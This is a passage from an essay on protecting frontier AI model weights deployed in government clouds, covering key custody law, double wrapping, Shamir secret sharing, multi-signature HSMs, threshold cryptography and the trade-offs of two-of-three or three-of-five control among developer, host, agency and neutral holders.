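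US law is less clear about forcing a company to use a key. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into an iPhone. The software would run only if Apple signed it with its own key. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the order. A developer ordered to unwrap data keys couldn't rely on the Apple case to refuse, particularly since unwrapping a key is routine and requires no new software.

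### Foreign governments on American clouds

A foreign agency that uses a US host has to consider US law as well as its own. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened.

The main argument for keeping keys in the agency's own country is that it limits what a foreign government can obtain by ordering the host to hand over data. If French officials hold the wrapping key in an HSM in France, a US order to the host yields only encrypted copies of the stored files. US authorities then have to ask the French government for the key, and it can refuse. The agency should not let a US company's local subsidiary run the HSM, because a court might find that the American parent controls it.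 The protection ends when the host decrypts a file for the model to process.

Local keys are much more useful for protecting a foreign agency's documents than for protecting the weights. The documents are the agency's own secrets, but the weights belong to the developer, and US authorities can approach an American developer directly. The agency's main interest in the weights is that the model keeps working.

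A host can still cut off service to a customer that holds its own encryption keys. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court. Whatever happened to that account, holding the key in The Hague would not have restored it, just as a government holding the key to a model's weights in Paris could not make an American server load the model.

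A foreign government that fears a cut-off needs the machines as well as the key. It could run the model in its own building with a local broker, much as a disconnected military site would. The host and the developer could then withhold new versions, repairs and technical support, but they couldn't stop the existing copy remotely unless it had a lease they controlled. The developer would have to place its weights in a building run by a foreign state, which its own government might not permit, and only the hardware's protections and a contract would keep that state from taking them.

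## Requiring two or more parties to unlock the weights

If one party holds the only key to a model's weights, that party can refuse to use the key, and anyone who steals it or coerces the party can unlock the weights. Under k-of-n control, any k of the n parties can unlock the weights together, but no smaller group can.

Joint control requires a scheme in which one party's key is useless without another's. Handing out several keys doesn't guarantee this. AWS's encryption library can wrap the same data key separately under several wrapping keys, and AWS explains that a reader needs only one of them to decrypt. This one-of-n arrangement protects against losing a key but gives a thief more keys to try to steal.

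### Wrapping each data key twice

Suppose the developer and the agency each run a key manager with its own wrapping key. They can protect each of the 20 data keys in the running example like this:

1. The developer encrypts a chunk of the weights with the data key, then wraps the data key under its own wrapping key.
2. The agency wraps the result again under its wrapping key. The developer stores this double-wrapped copy beside the chunk and erases the other copies of the data key.
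3. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the double-wrapped key to the agency's manager, which removes the outer layer.
4. The server sends what remains to the developer's manager, which removes the inner layer and returns the readable data key.

Both parties must take part to unlock the weights, so either can block the other. Nobody ever assembles a combined key, because each wrapping key stays in its owner's key manager.

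The order of the layers matters because whoever removes the inner one sees the readable data key. In this example, the developer removes it and already has the original weights. If the agency removed it instead, the agency could record the data keys and decrypt any copy of the files it obtained.

AWS and Microsoft apply the two layers of encryption in opposite orders. In an external key store, AWS applies the inner layer, so AWS sees the data key. Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* describes a product for Office documents in which the customer's layer is inside and Azure's is outside, so Azure's key alone never exposes a document. The customer loses the cloud services that need to read its files, including malware scanning of attachments, search and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft intends the product for an organisation's most sensitive data, which it puts at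 about 5% of the total. A model's weights are sensitive enough to qualify, but a server has to read the weights to run the model, so changing the order of the layers doesn't hide the weights from the host.

Double wrapping requires both parties for every unlock. Three parties could get two-of-three control by storing a separate double-wrapped copy of each key for each pair of parties, which would mean 60 wrapped keys instead of 20.

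### Shamir's secret sharing

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a neater method in 1979. It splits a key into n shares so that any k of them are enough to reconstruct the key, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. For k = 2, the method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Take a toy key, the number 42. The developer picks a random slope, say 17, and gives holder number x the share

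42 + 17x (mod 101),

where "mod 101" means keeping the remainder after division by 101. The three shares are 59, 76 and 93. Holders 1 and 3 can recover the key by finding where their line crosses zero:

(3 × 59 − 1 × 93) / (3 − 1) = 42.

Holder 2 knows only the number 76. A slope of 33 would fit a key of 10, a slope of 83 would fit a key of 11, and every other possible key fits some slope too. The share therefore doesn't narrow down the key at all. A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime number than 101, and a higher k needs a curve with more random terms:

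share(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where S is the key, p is the prime and the other coefficients are random.

The whole key exists in one place when somebody splits it, and again whenever the holders combine their shares. Whoever runs the machine that combines them could save a copy and never need the holders again, so a host whose server combined the shares of a wrapping key could keep that key after a single load. The holders can reduce this risk if each of them checks the attestation of a program in a protected environment and encrypts their share so that only that program can read it. They then depend on the program to erase the key.

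A dishonest holder could submit a false share. AES-GCM decryption would then fail, and the honest holders could try another pair of shares. A thief who steals one share this year and another next year is harder to deal with. To guard against this, the holders can periodically switch to a new random line that still gives 42 and destroy their old shares. An old share can't be combined with a new one to recover the key, but switching doesn't help if the thief already has two shares from the same set.

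### Several signatures for one HSM

The parties can also leave the wrapping key whole inside an HSM and require several approvals before anyone uses it. Each party has a private signing key, and a key broker handles the requests:

1. The server sends its attestation and public transport key. The broker prepares a request that identifies the server, the data keys it wants and a time limit.
2. Each party checks the request and signs it if it agrees.
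3. The broker verifies the signatures against a stored list of approvers and counts them.
4. If there are at least k, the HSM unwraps the data keys, and the broker encrypts them with the server's transport key.

The signatures should cover the transport key, so that nobody can reuse an approval for one server on another. A party can approve requests overnight without staff by running a program that signs any request meeting its rules, but the program will also sign improper requests that the rules fail to exclude.

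The HSM always holds the whole wrapping key, so it matters who runs the device and where approvals are counted. If only the broker's software counts signatures, an administrator might change the software or send a request straight to the HSM. The joint signatures in the Weight Custody Manifest don't prevent this. Some HSMs can count approvals internally, as they do when they require a quorum of officers to restore a backup. The HSM should also require a quorum to change its own rules. Even then, whoever runs the building can switch the HSM off, so the parties need a second one on someone else's premises to keep one party from blocking the rest.

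Anthropic has tried a form of joint approval with a government. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that OpenMined ran with the company and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The institute tested a model on a biology dataset that Anthropic couldn't see, while Anthropic kept the weights secret from the institute. Each side could approve or deny every computation. The trial is encouraging, but an evaluation that either party could stop doesn't show that joint approval would work for a service that an agency depends on all day. The paper also treats using the method on the largest frontier models as a further step.

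### Using a key that nobody assembles

Threshold cryptography removes the need for a machine that combines the key shares. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes schemes in which several parties jointly carry out a cryptographic operation "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". To unwrap a data key in a typical scheme for public-key encryption, each holder applies its share to the wrapped key and returns a partial result. Enough partial results produce the readable data key without disclosing the shares. The parties can also generate the wrapping key jointly, so that it never exists whole.

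| Construction | Where the whole wrapping key exists | Who could copy it there |
|---|---|---|
| Double wrapping | There are two keys, each in its owner's manager | Each owner, but only its own key |
| Shamir's secret sharing | On the machine that splits it and the one that combines the shares | Whoever runs those machines |
| Several signed approvals | In the HSM, all the time | Nobody, if the HSM blocks export as intended |
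| Threshold cryptography | Nowhere, if the parties also generate it jointly | Nobody, unless k holders conspire |

In every case, the server that loads the model still receives readable data keys.

Key services usually wrap data keys with AES, a symmetric cipher that is hard to split among several parties because its steps don't combine as simply as those of many public-key systems. NIST's call includes threshold versions of AES, and two teams presented designs in the first round. NIST also asks that the output of threshold schemes work with ordinary software, which would let an agency adopt one without replacing the systems around it.

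NIST is still collecting proposals. It published the call in January 2026 and had gathered 60 preview write-ups by the end of the third round of talks on 13 October. As of November, it hadn't set deadlines for the full packages, which must include a specification, open-source code and test results. Public analysis will follow. Brandão and Peralta say the aim is to build reference material for future recommendations, so an agency can't yet buy a product that meets a NIST standard for multi-party unlocking. NIST's remit also excludes national security information, so a classified system would need approval from another body, normally the NSA.

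### Why two holders aren't enough

The developer doesn't want the agency to unlock the weights on its own, and the agency doesn't want the developer to be able to block access on its own.

If one holder must not be able to unlock the weights alone, k has to be at least 2. If one holder must not be able to block the others alone, the remaining n − 1 holders have to be enough, so k can be at most n − 1. Together,

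2 ≤ k ≤ n − 1,

which requires n to be at least 3. With two holders, k would have to be at least 2 and at most 1. A developer and an agency by themselves therefore have to choose. Under two-of-two control either can block the other, and under one-of-two control either can unlock the weights alone. Neither better hardware nor a cleverer protocol changes this.

The same reasoning covers larger groups. To withstand c holders who conspire to unlock the weights, and separately b holders who refuse to help, the parties need

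n ≥ c + b + 1.

Withstanding two of each takes five holders and a threshold of three.

Suppose each holder is available 99% of the time and has a 5% chance of being compromised while the model is in service. The 5% is only an assumption, and the calculation treats the holders as independent. Under two-of-three control, the weights stay available if all three holders are up or exactly one is down:

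0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 99.97%.

They become exposed if an attacker compromises at least two holders:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%.

| Control | Availability | Expected time in a year when nobody can unlock | Chance that an attacker can unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 99% | 88 hours | 5% |
| Two-of-two | 98.01% | 174 hours | 0.25% |
| One-of-three | 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 14.3% |
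| Two-of-three | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | 0.73% |
| Three-of-three | 97.0% | 260 hours | 0.0125% |
| Three-of-five | 99.999% | 5 minutes | 0.12% |

Two-of-three control is more secure and more available than a single holder. One-of-three is nearly always available but almost triples the chance of exposure, while three-of-three is very secure but would be unavailable for nearly 11 days a year. Three-of-five is more secure and more available than two-of-three, but the parties would have to find five suitable holders, and even a third may be difficult to find.

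### When the holders aren't independent

One government order might bind all three holders. If there is a 2% chance of this, on top of the separate risks, the exposure rises from 0.73% to about 2.7% under two-of-three control, and from 0.0125% to about 2.0% under three-of-three. Most of the relative difference between the two disappears, and adding more holders under the same government can't bring the exposure below 2%. Outages can also have a common cause, for example if all three holders install the same faulty update from one HSM vendor.

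Two holders may also side against the third. In a government cloud, the obvious three holders are the developer, the host and the agency, but under two-of-three control the host and the agency could unlock the weights without the developer. The host may have good reason to help the agency, which may be a much more valuable customer than the developer. If Anthropic, its host and the Pentagon had used this arrangement for Claude in February 2026, the Pentagon would have needed only the host's cooperation to keep loading the model. An agency might consider this the main purpose of the arrangement, but it would leave the developer without a veto whenever the other two agreed.

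The developer and the host could also unlock the weights without the agency, but that is less worrying because the developer already has the originals. The table also understates the risk of theft from the developer, because an attacker who breaks in there might find the unencrypted weights and not need the developer's share. Shared control protects only the deployed copy, so it can't make the model safer than the copy in the developer's own storage.

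### Candidates for the third holder

The **host** is the most convenient choice because it already has the equipment and, in a classified region, the cleared staff. But giving it a share does little to protect the agency from being blocked, since the host can refuse to run the servers whether or not it has one. The share also creates another way to unlock the weights without adding a neutral party.

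**Another agency**, perhaps one with a duty to oversee the first, could hold the share on the same classified network. This would guard against a rogue official or a stolen password in the agency that uses the model, but not against a head of government who wanted the model unlocked. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models applied to every federal agency, and a president could presumably instruct two agencies to unlock a model as easily as one.

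The US government tried something similar for telephone encryption in the 1990s with the Clipper chip. Each chip had a key that investigators with legal authority could use to decrypt calls, and the government split each key between NIST and a division of the Treasury so that neither could decrypt a call alone. But both belonged to the executive branch, so the split did little to reassure people who distrusted the government as a whole. Few customers bought the chips, and the programme failed.

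A **court-supervised agent** would be more independent of the president and could hear both sides before acting. A court is far too slow to approve each server restart and would be better suited to rare decisions, such as whether an agency may keep a model after its contract ends. The rest of the time, the agent could follow standing rules and ask the judge only when the developer and the agency disagree.

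A **private escrow agent** is the most familiar commercial option. Software companies sometimes deposit source code with such an agent, which releases it to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An escrow agent for weights would need a similar contract, with release conditions precise enough that the agent never has to judge which party is right. It would also have to answer requests around the clock, and it could be bribed, sued or bankrupted. In a classified deployment, its staff would depend on the government for their clearances, which would make the agent less independent in practice.

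An international group of holders would be even more independent, because no single government could give orders to all of them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the author calls work in progress, outlines a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. The project would distribute parts of the encrypted weights to its founding members, if technically feasible, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The aim is to keep the United States from taking sole control after the project succeeds.

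With the nine founding members that Forethought lists, this would be six-of-nine control. No country could unlock the weights alone, and it would take four to block the rest. But the plan also gives the United States 52% of the votes and requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions, such as releasing the weights. The United States could block the vote while the other eight countries still had enough key shares to decrypt the weights. Written rules and key shares can easily conflict like this, and in a real dispute, access to the files would depend on the shares.

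No developer or agency appears to have announced an arrangement for a frontier model in which a neutral third party holds a share of the key.

### Different thresholds for different acts

The parties can require a different number of approvals for each action. They could let one party suspend new loads, require two to restore them, and require all three to export the wrapping key.

| Act | Approvals |
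|---|---|
| Suspend new loads | One |
| Restore access after a suspension | Two |
| Load the weights on an approved server | Two, usually given in advance by automatic rules |
| Export the wrapping key | Three |
| Approve new software that may receive data keys | Three, or two including the developer |
| Change the approvers or these thresholds | Three |

A low threshold for suspension makes sense because any party might notice a theft first, and a mistaken suspension is reversible. On the earlier assumptions, there is a 14.3% chance that an attacker compromises at least one holder and can then suspend the model. The other two can restore it, so the attacker can delay its use but not block it permanently. The rules should stop one party from suspending the model each time the others restore it, perhaps by requiring a second approval for another suspension within a week.

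Export should require the most approvals because nobody can undo it. A veto over export disrupts the agency's work relatively little, since the agency can still load the model with two approvals.

The last two rows close loopholes. If two parties could approve any software, the host and the agency could approve a program that writes the readable weights to a disk, which would have the same effect as exporting the key. Requiring all three approvals prevents this but lets any one party hold up an urgent security patch. The parties could instead accept two approvals as long as one is the developer's, because the developer has the most to lose from a leak, but the developer could then still block a patch. Similarly, if two parties could change the list of approvers, they could replace the third with an ally and then export the key. But if the change always needs all three, nobody can replace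 an escrow agent that has gone bankrupt. If two parties are allowed to replace the third, a long notice period would at least give it time to go to court.

Secret sharing with a single key can't enforce a separate threshold for each act on a list like this. Any two holders in a two-of-three scheme can reconstruct the whole key and then do everything it permits, including exporting it. Separate thresholds need either several keys or an HSM that checks the approvals for each act. Forethought combines different mechanisms, giving most decisions to a simple majority and giving leaders of all the founding members access to "kill switches" at the data centres.

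### Joint control after the weights are in memory

All of these arrangements govern the release of the key. Once two parties have approved a load, the server has the decrypted weights and can keep answering requests without further approval. The parties could make the authorization expire periodically and require two approvals to renew it, but then a dispute between them could stop a working model.

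Researchers have proposed ways to keep joint control while the model runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which nobody can train or run a model unless all parties agree. In one version, each party keeps part of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a monitored data centre could perform a small but crucial part of the computation, such as one layer of the model, while other data centres do the rest, so that the model would stop running if the monitored centre stopped.

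In a government cloud, the developer could run one layer of the model and the host could run the others. The server would have to contact the developer for every token, so with a network round trip of 35 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take an extra 35 seconds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this kind of overhead a fundamental limitation of splitting a model. The host might also be able to train a replacement for the developer's layer, since it would see all of that layer's inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points to research on how much computation that would take. The agency would also give the developer a veto over every answer, which is far more control than most developers get from holding a key.

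Homomorphic encryption would let the model run without decrypting its weights, and the parties could share control over decrypting the results. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, existing frameworks are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. The trillion-parameter model in the running example is more than 10,000 times larger.
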